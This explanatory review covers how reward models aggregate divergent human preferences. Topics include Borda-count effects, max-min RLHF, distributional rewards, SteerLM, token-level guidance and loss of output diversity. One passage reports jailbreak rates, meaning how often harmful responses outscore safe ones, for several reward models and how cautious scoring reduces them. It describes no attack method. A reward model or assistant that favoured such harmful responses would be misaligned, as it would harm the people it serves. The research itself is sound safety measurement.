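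*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany et al., 2025) gives an example with three equally common types of reader, who prefer summaries of different lengths. The first type values long summaries at 4, medium ones at 1 and short ones at 0. The second has the reverse preferences, and the third values medium ones at 1 and the others at 0. Long and short summaries each have an average value of 1.33, compared with 1 for medium ones. Yet medium summaries win 50.3% of their comparisons, while long and short ones each win 49.8%. This small lead is enough for best-of-n to return a medium summary every time, although only the third type prefers it, and only slightly.

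A synthetic experiment by Siththaranjan and colleagues shows the same pattern in a fitted model. Every option was a number between 0 and 1. Below 0.8, everyone valued an option at its own number. From 0.8 upwards, an option was worth double its number in half of the judgements and zero in the other half, so its average value was still its own number. An option just below 0.8 won about 90% of its comparisons, while options from 0.8 upwards won only 45% to 55%. An ordinary reward model's scores closely followed these win rates instead of the average values, so the model ranked the options with the highest averages below many others.

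### The answers people compare also matter

A Borda count depends on which alternatives people see. In the example with A, B and C, answer B leads only because it always beats C. If C makes up less than a fifth of the responses in the comparisons, A has the higher count and the reward model ranks it first, even though nobody's preferences have changed.

This is a practical problem because language models tend to write the same answer many times in slightly different words. Halpern and colleagues explain that these near-copies can change the scores of unrelated answers. One remedy is to give less weight to responses that resemble many others, but someone has to decide how to measure similarity. Developers might disagree about whether two answers with the same facts but different lengths are near-copies or offer a meaningful choice.

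Shirali and colleagues estimated how often this could matter using 1,519 questions from surveys by the Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation. They fitted values to each political group's answers, then calculated Borda counts while varying how often each option appeared. The ranking could change for 306 questions (20%), and the top option could change for 136. For half of the 306, shifting less than 23% of the appearances from some options to others was enough to change the ranking.

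In one example, 5,101 people were asked how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle for their next purchase. When all four options were equally common, the Borda count ranked the third option first, although it was only the second or third choice of Republicans, Democrats and people with neither leaning. Averaging the groups' fitted values ranked "not at all likely" first. Both results depend on assuming that a group's answer percentages reveal how much its members value each option, so the example is better evidence that the two rules disagree than that either gives the right answer.

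Borda counting also gives annotators a reason to misreport their preferences. The 60% who like A best could claim to prefer C to B. B's average would fall from 70% to 40%, and A would win with 60%.

An and colleagues propose loss functions that approximate other voting rules, and test them only on synthetic data. One approximates the Copeland rule, which counts how many head-to-head contests an answer wins and so would choose A in the example. This rule prevents a compromise from beating the majority's choice, but it would still select the long answer when 30% of people want a short one, because the long answer wins the only contest.

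### What anonymous choices can't reveal

Anonymous choices don't contain enough information for a developer to detect these problems. In the earlier example, 70% of people gained 1 unit from the long answer, 30% lost 5, and 51.4% of choices favoured it. The percentage would be the same if everyone preferred the long answer by 0.055 units. The average difference is −0.8 in the first population and +0.055 in the second, so the best answer differs between them, but a developer can't tell which population produced the choices by collecting more comparisons of the same kind.

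Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, even when people choose with complete consistency, no method can always recover the ranking by average value from such data. Shirali and colleagues extend the result to any continuous model of how people choose, including Bradley-Terry.

Linking two choices to the same person helps a great deal, as the previous section mentioned. Suppose 70% of all choices favour long answers, and each person makes two similar choices:

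| Population | Both long | One of each | Both short |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone chooses long 70% of the time | 49% | 42% | 9% |
| 70% always choose long, 30% always choose short | 70% | 0% | 30% |

Subtracting 0.7² from the share who chose long both times gives the variance of people's individual probabilities of choosing long, which is 0 for the uniform population and 0.21 for the divided one.

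Surveys of the field differ on how much data is needed to identify the types of annotator. Raheja and Pochhi write that it requires rankings of three or more responses, while Halpern and colleagues report that two comparisons per person can be enough under mild structural conditions. These claims are closer than they look, because a ranking of three responses also contains several choices by the same person.

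### Scores with a spread

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose a method that works with ordinary anonymous data. Their reward model outputs a distribution of scores for each response, which should be wide when people disagree about it. In the simpler version, the distribution is a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation s, and the predicted probability that people prefer response a to response b is

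Φ((μₐ − μ_b) / √(sₐ² + s_b²))

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. A single pair can't separate the two parts of this fraction, because a small gap with a small spread gives the same prediction as a large gap with a large spread. The model has to work out the spread from how each response fares against many others, and it relies on the assumed shape of the distributions.

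The researchers tested the method on HH-RLHF, an Anthropic dataset that combines two kinds of comparison. In one half, annotators chose the more helpful response, and in the other half the less harmful one. The reward model's input didn't include which half a pair came from. To measure the effect of this missing information, the researchers calculated the share of the total variation in scores that came from differences between responses rather than from the spread of possible scores for each response. This share was 0.89 for a model trained on the helpfulness data, 0.77 for one trained on the harmlessness data and only 0.53 for one trained on both, so the method detected the disagreement in the combined data.

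The evaluation also covered jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a language model give a harmful response. The jailbreak rate is the share of these prompts where the reward model scores the harmful response above a safe one. In the "cautious" rows, responses are ranked by the 1st percentile of the score distribution instead of its mean. The categorical version replaces the bell curve with probabilities for a fixed set of scores.

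| Reward model | Training data | Jailbreak rate | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Ordinary | Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Ordinary | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Bell curve, mean | Both | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Bell curve, cautious | Both | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Categorical, mean | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Categorical, cautious | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

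The cautious categorical score roughly halved the ordinary model's jailbreak rate and lowered accuracy on helpfulness by 2 points. It works here because the scores for helpful but harmful responses have a wide spread. It could make profile matching worse, because a very short answer that some readers love and others hate also has a wide spread, so a cautious selector would avoid it even for a reader who asked for it. The spread is more useful for finding prompts on which readers disagree, where asking for a target profile would help most.

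### Averages and worst-off groups

Other remedies estimate separate scores for different types of people. A developer then needs a rule for choosing one response for everyone, and researchers disagree about which rule is best.

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, argue for protecting the group that does worst. They first prove a limit on what a single reward model can do. If s is a group's share of the population, ε measures how far its preferences differ from the other groups', and D bounds the size of the features that the reward model uses, then the distance between the pooled model's parameters and the group's own is at least

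ε · (1 − s) / (4D)

When two groups are equally distinctive, this minimum is nine times as large for the one with 10% of the population as for the one with 90%. In an experiment with film reviews, most simulated annotators preferred positive reviews regardless of length, while the minority preferred concise ones regardless of sentiment. A language model trained on the pooled reward wrote very positive reviews that didn't reflect the minority's preference for concision, even though the two preferences didn't conflict.

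The max-min method divides people into groups using expectation-maximisation, an algorithm that alternates between estimating which group's reward model best explains each person's choices and refitting the models to the resulting groups. The method then trains the language model to maximise the minimum of the groups' rewards, hence its name.

Applied to best-of-n, the rules can select three different answers from the same batch:

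| Answer | Value to the 70% | Value to the 30% | Average | Lowest | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long | 2 | −5 | −0.1 | −5 | 60% |
| Medium | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.2 | −0.5 | 49% |
| Short | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 42% |

The pooled reward model selects the long answer, the average selects the medium one and max-min selects the short one.

Shirali and colleagues object that max-min needs information that comparisons can't provide. Each group's scores have an arbitrary zero point, as the first section explained. If the minority's values rise by 10, they become 5, 9.5 and 10. The lowest values are then 2, 0.5 and 0, and max-min selects the long answer. The averages all rise by 3, so their order stays the same. Shirali and colleagues prove that, under weak conditions, only a weighted average gives the same ranking for every set of values consistent with the data. They add that weighting people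 unequally would need strong justification.

This is a good argument against applying max-min to raw Bradley-Terry scores, but not against the aim of protecting the worst-off. A developer could set a common zero point, for example by scoring every group's gain relative to a typical answer from the base model. Choosing that point is a decision about fairness, which the data can't settle. Shirali and colleagues themselves say a policymaker might want to give disadvantaged people more weight.

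Averaging also assumes that people who choose more consistently have stronger preferences. Someone who picks short answers every time appears to care more than someone who wavers, but the person who wavers may care more and find the choice harder. The weights need to reflect the size of each group. Wu and Bodhwani note that if all components count equally, splitting one viewpoint into two increases its influence even if nobody changes their mind.

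### The data each remedy needs

The average can't be learned from anonymous choices, so Shirali and colleagues worked out how it could be learned with more information. Their cheapest method needs only pairs of choices linked to the same person. It estimates the variance V of people's score gaps and uses it to correct the predicted preference:

σ(average gap) + ½ · σ″(average gap) · V

where σ″ is the curvature of the logistic function. In the earlier example the average gap is −0.8, which on its own would predict that 31% of choices favour the long answer. The true figure is 51%. The correction changes the prediction to 62%, so it moves in the right direction but overshoots, because the approximation is poor when preferences are this divided. In a simulation with three types of user, the correction did make the trained model favour the responses with the highest average value.

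A more exact method asks one person of every type about every pair and trains only on unanimous choices. Suppose there are two equally common types, one that scores the long answer 1 point higher and one that scores the short answer 5 points higher. They both choose the long answer with probability 0.731 × 0.007 = 0.5% and the short one with probability 0.269 × 0.993 = 26.7%. The logarithm of the ratio of these probabilities is −4, exactly the sum of the two score gaps, 1 and −5. Unanimous choices reflect strength of preference because the type with the weaker preference more often chooses the answer it likes less.

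The unanimous-choice method leaves 73% of the comparisons in this example unused. Shirali and colleagues prove that this is unavoidable for methods that train the language model directly on the choices, if there are more than three types. They tested the unanimous-choice method on HH-RLHF prompts with three simulated types, who preferred long, short and medium-length text. A reward model trained on unanimous choices agreed with the true average on 93.9% of test pairs, compared with 89.6% for one trained on anonymous choices.

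| Remedy | What the developer needs |
|---|---|
| Score distributions (Siththaranjan and colleagues) | Ordinary anonymous choices |
| Corrected average (Shirali and colleagues) | Pairs of choices linked to the same person |
| Unanimous choices (Shirali and colleagues) | A choice from every type of person on every pair |
| Separate models, averaged or used for max-min | Enough choices from each type, and a way to assign people to types |

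Shirali and colleagues suggest separate models as the practical option when a developer can identify the types, although each type requires additional training and storage. *MPO* (2025) lists further drawbacks of max-min training, including instability and compute-intensive reinforcement learning. Best-of-n avoids the reinforcement learning because it only scores each candidate with every group's model. Wu and Bodhwani warn that when an algorithm finds the groups, a component that predicts choices well may not correspond to any real community.

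The groups do not need to be combined for a reader with a stated profile. If the reader likes short answers and the developer has a separate reward model for people who do, the selector can use that model.

### Which majority?

A pooled reward model learns from the people who labelled its data, and most of them may prefer something that most of its users do not. Suppose 80% of people in group 1 prefer long answers, but only 20% of people in group 2 do. If group 1 supplies 80% of the annotations but makes up only 30% of the users, 68% of the recorded choices favour long answers, while only 38% of users prefer them. Best-of-n selection then picks long answers even though most users want short ones.

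If the dataset records each annotator's group, the developer can correct this by weighting each group's choices by its share of users. This assumes that annotators have similar preferences to other members of their group, but they may read more carefully or know more about language models. Reweighting also only replaces the annotators' majority preference with the users' majority preference. After the correction, best-of-n returns the short answer every time, so the 38% who don't want it never get the answer they prefer.

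The Pell Grant example involves both problems. Most of the customers who gave feedback were high-income students, but the assistant might need to serve every applicant. If most applicants were low-income, reweighting the feedback would be enough. If low-income students were still a minority, the company would have to account for how much the information matters to them, or identify which students need it.

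### An audit of seven reward models

Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, tested whether reward models agree more with some social groups than with others. The audit covered seven open models: Beaver, LLM-Blender, Starling, UltraRM and three from the OpenAssistant project. The human answers came mainly from OpinionQA, which contains 493 Pew survey questions and the answers of 60 groups defined by features such as age, income, religion and political party.

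For each question, Elle had the reward model score every possible answer, then turned the scores into percentages with the same formula that soft best-of-n uses at λ = 1. The alignment between the model and a group is

average over questions of 1 − W / (N − 1)

where N is the number of options and W is the Wasserstein distance, which measures how much of one distribution has to move, and how many steps, to turn it into the other. Suppose a model's percentages for four ordered options are 40, 30, 20 and 10, and a group's are 10, 20, 30 and 40. Then W is 1, so the alignment is 1 − 1/3 = 0.67. Identical distributions would give 1.

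The level of alignment depended mostly on the reward model. On PRISM, which used a different distance measure, alignment with the participants as a whole ranged from 0.732 for Beaver to 0.930 for OpenAssistant's 7-billion-parameter model. The order of the groups was more consistent across models, with an average correlation of 0.67 between rankings, where 1 means identical order. The correlation was highest for rankings of income groups (0.91), political parties (0.83) and age groups (0.80), and much lower for education (0.42) and ethnicity (0.30).

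The models aligned best with people from the American South and people with less formal education. They also aligned relatively well with people whose incomes were below $30,000 and supporters of a party other than the main two. They aligned less well with some religious groups and people with more extreme political views.

These results show consistent differences between groups, but not that the models favour a majority. The best-aligned groups aren't obviously the ones that supplied most of the training data, and some of that data didn't come directly from people. UltraRM, for example, was trained partly on GPT-4's ratings.

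Part of the ranking could also come from the alignment measure itself. Reward models differ greatly in the scale of their scores, and a model with small gaps between scores gives every option nearly the same percentage. If all four options get 25%, the model's alignment is 1 with a group that divides evenly and 0.70 with a group that splits 70%, 10%, 10% and 10%. The second group ranks lower because its members agree with each other, not because the model scores a different answer higher. People with extreme political views may well be such a group. Comparing the rankings with those of a model that scores all options equally would show how large this effect is.

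All seven models date from 2023, and Elle gathered most of the data in the third quarter of 2024. The audit therefore covers an older generation of scalar models, not the reward models trained to follow written principles. More recent evidence suggests that shared leanings persist. All the EVALUESTEER judges preferred secular answers by default, and the reward models that Adams and colleagues tested were more accurate for an all-high profile than for an all-low one.

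### Prompting the models to take a group's side

Elle also tried to steer the reward models by describing a group in the prompt. The description was either a short biography, such as "I was born as a female," an instruction to answer as a member of the group, or a survey question about the trait with its answer.

None of the three methods worked reliably. Elle measured how much each one changed the models' alignment with the described group and found effect sizes of 0.086, 0.148 and 0.064. By a common rule of thumb, 0.1 is small and 0.3 is medium. The differences were statistically significant, but most models aligned better with the group when they received no description of it.

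This is unsurprising, since ordinary scalar reward models aren't trained to use such prompts. In a separate test, the same kinds of prompt changed the scores, but not in a consistent or useful direction. They made Beaver and LLM-Blender more likely to prefer stereotyped sentences, and one of the OpenAssistant models less likely.

### Movement towards a measured target

To check whether steering is faithful, Wu and Bodhwani propose comparing the output with the group's measured answers both before and after:

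improvement = distance before steering − distance after steering

Suppose a survey finds that a group's answers to a question divide 70%, 20% and 10%. The distance between the model's answers and the group's is total variation, the share of answers that would have to change to make the two distributions equal. A positive number means steering brought the model closer to the group.

| Model's answers | Distance moved | Distance to the group | Improvement |
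|---|---|---|---|
| Before steering: 40, 40, 20 | – | 0.3 | – |
| Steered by method 1: 60, 30, 10 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Steered by method 2: 100, 0, 0 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0 |

Method 2 changes the answers three times as much as method 1 but does not improve them. Like a stereotype, it presents the group's most common opinion as its only one. An evaluation that checked only whether the output changed with the group's name would rank method 2 first.

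Wu and Bodhwani also recommend checking that the improvement survives rewording of the description and that steering doesn't damage unrelated abilities. Steering should change very little on questions where groups give similar answers, because a model that produces differences there is relying on stereotypes. Matching the whole population isn't enough either. If two equally large groups choose an option 80% and 20% of the time, a model that swaps these rates still gets the overall 50% right but is wrong about each group by 60 percentage points.

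Best-of-n has a further problem with this test, because selecting the highest score returns the most common answer every time, as in method 2, even if the reward model's scores reproduce a group's 70/20/10 split perfectly. The selected answers are then no closer to the group's answers than the unsteered ones are, and the 30% who chose something else never get the answer they chose, like the minority who wanted a short answer about tides.

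## When few of the sampled responses match the target

Every selection method so far can only return a response that the base model has already written. If all 16 candidates are long, even a reward model that scores brevity perfectly can only select a long answer.

Suppose each sample has an independent probability p of matching the target. The chance that n samples include at least one match is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 95% and solving for n gives

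n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

| Probability of a match, p | Chance of a match in 16 samples | Samples needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 81% | 29 |
| 0.01 | 15% | 299 |
| 0.001 | 1.6% | 2,995 |

For small p, the answer is close to 3/p. Drawing 1/p samples gives only about a 63% chance.

Matching responses can become rare when a profile has several attributes. If a fifth of responses have the right length, a fifth have the right complexity and a fifth have the right tone, and the three are independent, only 1 in 125 has all of them. A 95% chance of at least one match then takes 373 samples, compared with 14 for one attribute. Correlations between attributes can make matches more or less common, since brief answers are often simple but rarely thorough.

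The average p can also be misleading, because p differs between prompts. If p is 0.2 for half of the prompts and 0.001 for the rest, the average is about 0.1, but 29 samples produce a match for only 51% of prompts. Raising that to 95% takes about 2,300 samples per prompt. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) describes a similar pattern in mathematics and coding, where the share of problems solved at least once rises slowly with more sampling because a few problems are very hard.

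### Why unusual responses become rarer

The base model in best-of-n is usually a chat model that has already been through preference training, which can lower p before selection begins. Suppose 10% of a model's answers are of an unusual kind and score 2 points below the rest. Training towards the tilted distribution at λ = 1 multiplies the odds of the unusual answers by e⁻², which reduces their share to 1.5%. The number of samples needed for a 95% chance of getting at least one rises from 29 to 201.

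The scores may also penalise unusual answers. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) explains that annotators tend to favour responses to which a language model already assigns high probability, even when the alternatives are equally correct. A reward model that predicts their choices perfectly will therefore favour conventional answers, and more data of the same kind won't correct this.

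Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, measured how much variety disappears at each stage of training in Olmo 3, a family of open models whose developers released a copy after every stage. They sampled 16 responses per prompt from 7-billion-parameter versions on 15 tasks and measured how much the responses to each prompt differed in meaning. The table shows the change at each stage as a percentage of the original pretrained model's variety.

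| Version | Imitating example responses | Preference training (DPO) | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think, which reasons before answering | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct, which answers directly | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero, which skips the first two stages | – | – | −7 | 93% |

Preference training removed a lot of variety from Instruct but little from Think, which had already lost most of its variety by imitating responses from two other models. By another measure, the 16 responses contained about 3.4 distinct meanings before training and 1.8 after. The wording stayed as varied or became more varied, so a batch can look diverse even when most of its answers mean the same thing.

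Some of the lost variety consisted of wrong answers, which are not worth recovering. To separate this from the loss of useful variety, Karouzos and colleagues repeated the measurement on correct answers only. 83% of the loss remained on a test of following formatting instructions, compared with 38% on a set of short programming problems. In creative writing, the trained models' stories beat the pretrained model's in over 97% of comparisons but were much more alike, which made unusual stories harder to find.

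*The One-Word Census* (2026) also found that most of the narrowing happened during the imitation stage. In a 32-billion-parameter Olmo model, the share of answers that matched the most common answer among language models rose from 23% to 54% at this stage and changed little afterward. Part of that rise came from the model learning to answer questions at all. However, *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* reports that some models are more varied than the text they should imitate, and that further fine-tuning can correct too much or too little variety.

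### False matches in a larger pool

Drawing more samples is the simplest response to a small p, but it relies on a scorer that can recognise the rare match. Suppose a checker accepts every true match and also wrongly accepts 2% of other responses. The share of accepted responses that are false matches is

(1 − p) · 0.02 / [p + (1 − p) · 0.02]

This comes to 15% when p = 0.1, 66% when p = 0.01 and 95% when p = 0.001, so the same checker is fairly reliable when the target is common but nearly useless when it is rare. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) applies a similar formula to mathematics problems and finds that the more attempts a model needs before an answer passes, the more likely that answer is to be wrong.

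If a system keeps sampling until a response passes, a larger budget makes it more likely to return an answer but doesn't make the answer more reliable. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, showed that this limits accuracy however large the budget. In their coding experiments, the best number of attempts was often below 10 when wrong answers were penalized. Weaker models also produced more wrong programs that passed the tests, so extra sampling couldn't make them as accurate as a much stronger model.

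Best-of-n can do better than a pass-or-fail checker if true matches tend to score higher than false ones. But *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* cites evidence that, as more responses are sampled, selection with a reward model stops improving well before the number of problems with at least one correct response stops growing. This is another form of the over-optimisation described earlier.

### Asking for the target in the prompt

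The easiest way to raise p is to tell the base model what the reader wants. If adding "answer in under 80 words" to the prompt raises the share of brief answers from 1% to 30%, the number of samples needed falls from 299 to 9. *Strategically Diverse Sampling for Self-Training* (2026) describes other prompting methods that make the samples more varied. Verbalized Sampling prompts a model for several distinct responses and a probability for each, and Diversified Sampling gives each attempt a different role or idea to work from.

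Karouzos and colleagues conclude that lost variety can't be restored at inference time alone, but their main test was to stop the Think models from reasoning before they answered, which left the variety of answers unchanged and lowered accuracy. This result is good evidence against that remedy, but not against asking for a different kind of answer.

Prompts are less reliable for exact amounts. *From Words to Widgets for Controllable LLM Generation* (2026) compared instructions such as "formality: 2/7" with a method that strengthens or weakens an attribute during generation. The experiments varied up to three attributes at once over seven levels, and a language model rated the results. On 30 of 35 dimensions, the rated level changed more steeply with the requested level under the new method than under prompting. A steeper change gives the user more range, but it doesn't guarantee that a request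 for level 2 produces text at level 2.

Training can also make a model better at responding to such requests. *Spectrum Tuning* (2025) reports that ordinary chat models have trouble adapting to examples in the prompt, and proposes a training method meant to preserve a wide range of outputs. On new tasks, models trained this way usually adapted as well as the pretrained model, and sometimes better.

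### SteerLM: training on labelled responses

SteerLM trains a language model to expect a target profile as part of its input. Dong, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *SteerLM*, built it in four steps:

1. They trained an attribute prediction model on Open Assistant, a public dataset of human-rated conversations. It reads a prompt and a response and writes out seven ratings from 0 to 9, such as "quality:6,toxicity:0,humor:9".
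2. They used it to label other datasets that had no ratings. This also smoothed out differences between strict and lenient annotators.
3. They trained a second language model to reproduce each response from its prompt and ratings.
4. They requested responses with the highest quality rating, had the attribute model label what came back, and trained on those responses with their new labels.

The loss in step 3 is

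loss = −log P(y | v, x)

where x is the prompt, v the list of ratings and y the response. Bad responses are useful here because the model sees them with low ratings and learns what a low rating means. At inference time, the user chooses v and the model writes a response to fit.

GPT-4 gave the 43-billion-parameter version a total score 4% higher than ChatGPT 3.5's on 80 prompts. Those tests all used one profile, with quality and helpfulness at their highest values and every other attribute at 0, so the scores measure answer quality for that profile but not how well the model follows different ones.

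### SteerLM 2.0: training towards a target distribution

SteerLM learns from whatever responses happen to carry a label, and nothing in its loss checks that a newly written response has the requested attributes. Wang and colleagues addressed this in SteerLM 2.0 by first defining the distribution the model should produce. By Bayes' rule, for requested attributes a,

P(y | a, x) ∝ P(a | x, y) · P(y | x)

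P(y | x) is the probability that an ordinary language model writes the response, and P(a | x, y) is the attribute model's probability that the response has the requested ratings. The product favours responses that are both natural and a good match.

Suppose the ordinary model writes 90% long answers and 10% brief ones. The attribute model gives a brief answer a 0.9 chance of having the requested verbosity and a long one a 0.05 chance. Multiplying these chances by the ordinary model's proportions gives 0.09 for brief answers and 0.045 for long ones, so brief answers make up two thirds of the target distribution. Three samples from the target distribution are enough for a 95% chance of a brief answer, compared with 29 from the ordinary model.

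Training then makes the generator Q as close as possible to this distribution, by minimising

average over a and x of KL( P(y | a, x) ‖ Q(y | a, x) )

where KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence. Nobody can list every possible response, so the team estimated this from samples. For each of 20,000 prompts, the original SteerLM model wrote ten responses, and each received a weight

w = P(a | x, y) · P(y | x) / Q′(y | a, x)

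where Q′ is the model that wrote it. Dividing by Q′ corrects for the fact that some responses were more likely than others to be sampled. Training raises the probability of responses whose share of the total weight exceeds the share that the current model would give them, and lowers the others.

With this method, the sampling problem occurs during training instead. If none of the ten responses fits the request, their weights still add up to 1, so the model learns to prefer the least bad of them. Starting from the original SteerLM model helps because it already tends to produce responses with the requested attributes. Repeating the process with the improved model helps further.

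Two rounds raised the average score on MT-Bench, a test with several requirements per prompt, from 8.17 to 8.28 out of 10. Scores on two other tests of helpfulness didn't improve. The team sampled responses for a single profile, so these results can't show whether SteerLM 2.0 reaches unusual targets more reliably.

### Guiding a response as it is written

Another option is to leave the base model unchanged and use a reward model to influence each step of its writing. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* uses a simplified model to show why this can need far fewer samples. Suppose each step of a response fits the target with probability one half, independently of the others, and the reader wants at least three quarters of the steps to fit:

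| Steps in the response | Chance that a whole response qualifies | Whole responses needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2.1% | 144 |
| 100 | 1 in 3.5 million | about 10.6 million |

If a selector instead draws two versions of every step and keeps the better one, an average of 1 − 0.5² = 75% of the steps fit, however long the response is. This only doubles the amount of text generated, but the reward model has to score every step. The calculation is also simplified, because in real text each sentence depends on the ones before it.

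Ordinary reward models aren't suited to this, because they learned to score finished responses. Lin, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *PARM*, note that scoring an unfinished response is often inaccurate, while completing every possible continuation in order to score it is expensive. They build on GenARM, a method that uses an autoregressive reward model. This is a language model trained on pairwise preferences so that its own probability for a whole response acts as the score:

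score(y) = log π_r(y₁) + log π_r(y₂) + … 

The score is a sum of the log-probabilities of each token (a word or piece of a word), given the prompt and the text so far, so the model can compute part of the score at every step. The training loss is the Bradley-Terry loss with these scores.

During generation, the system multiplies the two models' probabilities for each possible next token and rescales them to add up to 1:

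new probability ∝ π_base(token) · π_r(token)^(1/β)

Suppose the base model, when explaining tides, gives "pull" a probability of 0.3 and "gravitation" 0.7. A reward model for plain language gives them 0.8 and 0.2. At β = 1 the products are 0.24 and 0.14, so the probability of "pull" rises to 63%. At β = 0.5 the reward model counts twice as much, and the probability rises to 87%.

GenARM trains a separate reward model for each attribute and raises that model's probabilities to the power αᵢ/β, where αᵢ is the user's weight for the attribute. Five attributes therefore require running five reward models for every token. Lin and colleagues replace them with one model, PARM, that takes the weights as an input. Only a small set of its parameters changes with the weights.

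For each token, PARM runs the base model once and the reward model once. The reward model can be much smaller, and Lin and colleagues used one with 7 billion parameters to guide a base model with 65 billion. If compute is proportional to the number of parameters, a guided response takes about 11% more compute than an ordinary one, whereas best-of-16 takes at least 16 times as much. But the method needs access to the base model's token probabilities, which many commercial services don't provide, and both models have to split text into the same tokens.

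### A multi-attribute result from 2026

Xie, Ban and colleagues (2026) simplified this design further in *UniARM*. Their reward model extracts the same features from the text for every user, then scales and shifts them according to the user's weights. They compared it with PARM on a safety task, where the weights trade off helpfulness against harmlessness.

UniARM increased hypervolume by 18.5% and the mean inner product by 30.2%, with no increase in generation time. When a small UniARM model guided a larger base model, hypervolume rose by 9.1% and the mean inner product by 6.8%. Hypervolume grows when the responses at different weights achieve better combinations of scores. The mean inner product is the weighted sum of the attribute scores, averaged over many sets of weights, so it rises when high scores fall on the attributes the user cares about.

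These percentages are hard to interpret because they depend on where zero lies on each scale. A rise in the mean inner product from 1.0 to 1.3 is a 30% gain. If every score were 10 points higher, the same improvement would take the mean from 11.0 to 11.3, a gain of less than 3%. The results are evidence that UniARM does better than PARM, but not that it matches users' requests 30% better. The preference labels used in training also came from other reward models, not from people.

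The weights in both methods set how much each attribute matters, so, like the weighted sums discussed earlier, they can't specify a 200-word answer. Guidance can still be useful before a distance rule selects a response. If it makes medium-length answers more common, the selector needs fewer samples to find one.

### Steering towards a goal made from examples

An earlier method replaces weights with examples of what the user wants. Nath, Slack and colleagues developed it at Scale AI and described it in *Learning Goal-Conditioned Representations for Language Reward Models* (2024). They trained the reward model in the ordinary way but added a second loss based on its internal states at different points in the text.

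For each pair of responses, training picks two points in the preferred response and makes the internal state at the earlier point more similar to the state at the later one. It also makes states from the preferred response less similar to states from the rejected one. Similarity is the cosine of the angle between two states, which ranges from −1 to 1. After training, the state partway through a response should indicate where the response is heading.

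To steer a model, the researchers took 20 HelpSteer responses with high ratings for helpfulness, correctness, coherence and complexity, and averaged their internal states to get a goal state. Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters then wrote responses using beam search, which keeps several unfinished responses at once, extends them and drops the weakest. The method scored each unfinished response by its similarity to the goal state. A comparison model was fine-tuned on the same 20 examples and scored unfinished responses by its own confidence.

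| Attribute judged by GPT-4 | Goal state preferred | Fine-tuned model preferred |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 54.8% | 45.2% |
| Correctness | 56.1% | 43.9% |
| Coherence | 58.3% | 41.8% |
| Complexity | 60.8% | 39.2% |

The abstract reports a 9.6% improvement in helpfulness, which is the difference in percentage points between the two win rates. The experiment tested only one goal, high ratings on every attribute. Showing that changing the examples changes the output in the right direction would require a second goal, such as correct but simple answers.

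In their mathematics experiments, Nath and colleagues took 50 solutions to each problem and discarded those whose similarity to a goal state for correct solutions fell below zero. On MATH, a set of competition problems, the share of correct solutions in the pool rose from 40% to 52%, and the accuracy of a majority vote rose from 55.6% to 59.6%. Stopping each solution as soon as its similarity became negative would have saved 56% of the generated tokens. A system could use those tokens to generate more candidates, although the filter also discards some correct solutions.

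### Producible and reachable responses

When a user doesn't get the response they want, the model may be unable to write it, or the user may be unable to get the model to write it. Vafa, Bentley and colleagues (2025), in *What's Producible May Not Be Reachable*, separate these causes:

total shortfall = (best imaginable − best producible) + (best producible − obtained)

The producibility gap is the difference in value between the ideal answer and the best answer the model could write. The steerability gap is the difference between that best answer and the one the reader receives. If a reader would value the ideal answer at 10, the model's best at 8, and the one they receive at 5, the producibility gap is 2 and the steerability gap is 3.

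For best-of-n, the second gap has two causes. If the best of the 16 candidates is worth 6, then 2 of the 3 missing points are lost because the batch doesn't contain the best answer, and 1 is lost because the selector chose the wrong candidate. A better reward model can recover only that 1 point. Changing the prompt, guiding generation or drawing more samples can help recover the other 2.

To measure steerability alone, Vafa and colleagues sampled an output from a model and asked people to reproduce it with the same model. Because the model had already produced the target, any shortfall came from steering. In the main study, 277 people tried to recreate 554 images with ten image generators and had five attempts each. Other people rated the results unsatisfactory 60% of the time, and the fifth attempt was closer to the target than the first in only 62% of cases.

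A smaller study used five language models and 118 rewritten news headlines. Participants saw the original headline and the target but couldn't use words that appeared only in the target. Raters were very satisfied with 17% of the results, and later attempts weren't reliably better than first ones. These results probably overstate the difficulty of matching a profile, because the word ban makes the task harder than most real requests and few people need one exact headline. A user who wants a correct, brief answer would accept many different responses.

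Much of the progress people made came from having several attempts. When a language model rewrote a participant's first image prompt without seeing the target, its best attempt achieved 52% of people's improvement when it had the same number of attempts as they did, and 87% when it had 20.

The researchers then let people choose between images instead of rewriting prompts. In each round, the system showed two variations of the current image, and the user picked one or kept the current image. The researchers used reinforcement learning with simulated users to set how different the variations should be at each stage. In a study with 500 participants, similarity to the target improved more than twice as much as with written prompts, and the final image was closer to the target than the first 74% of the time, compared with 55% for prompts. Each choice moved the next pair of candidates closer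 to what the user wanted, even though the users' ability to choose stayed the same.
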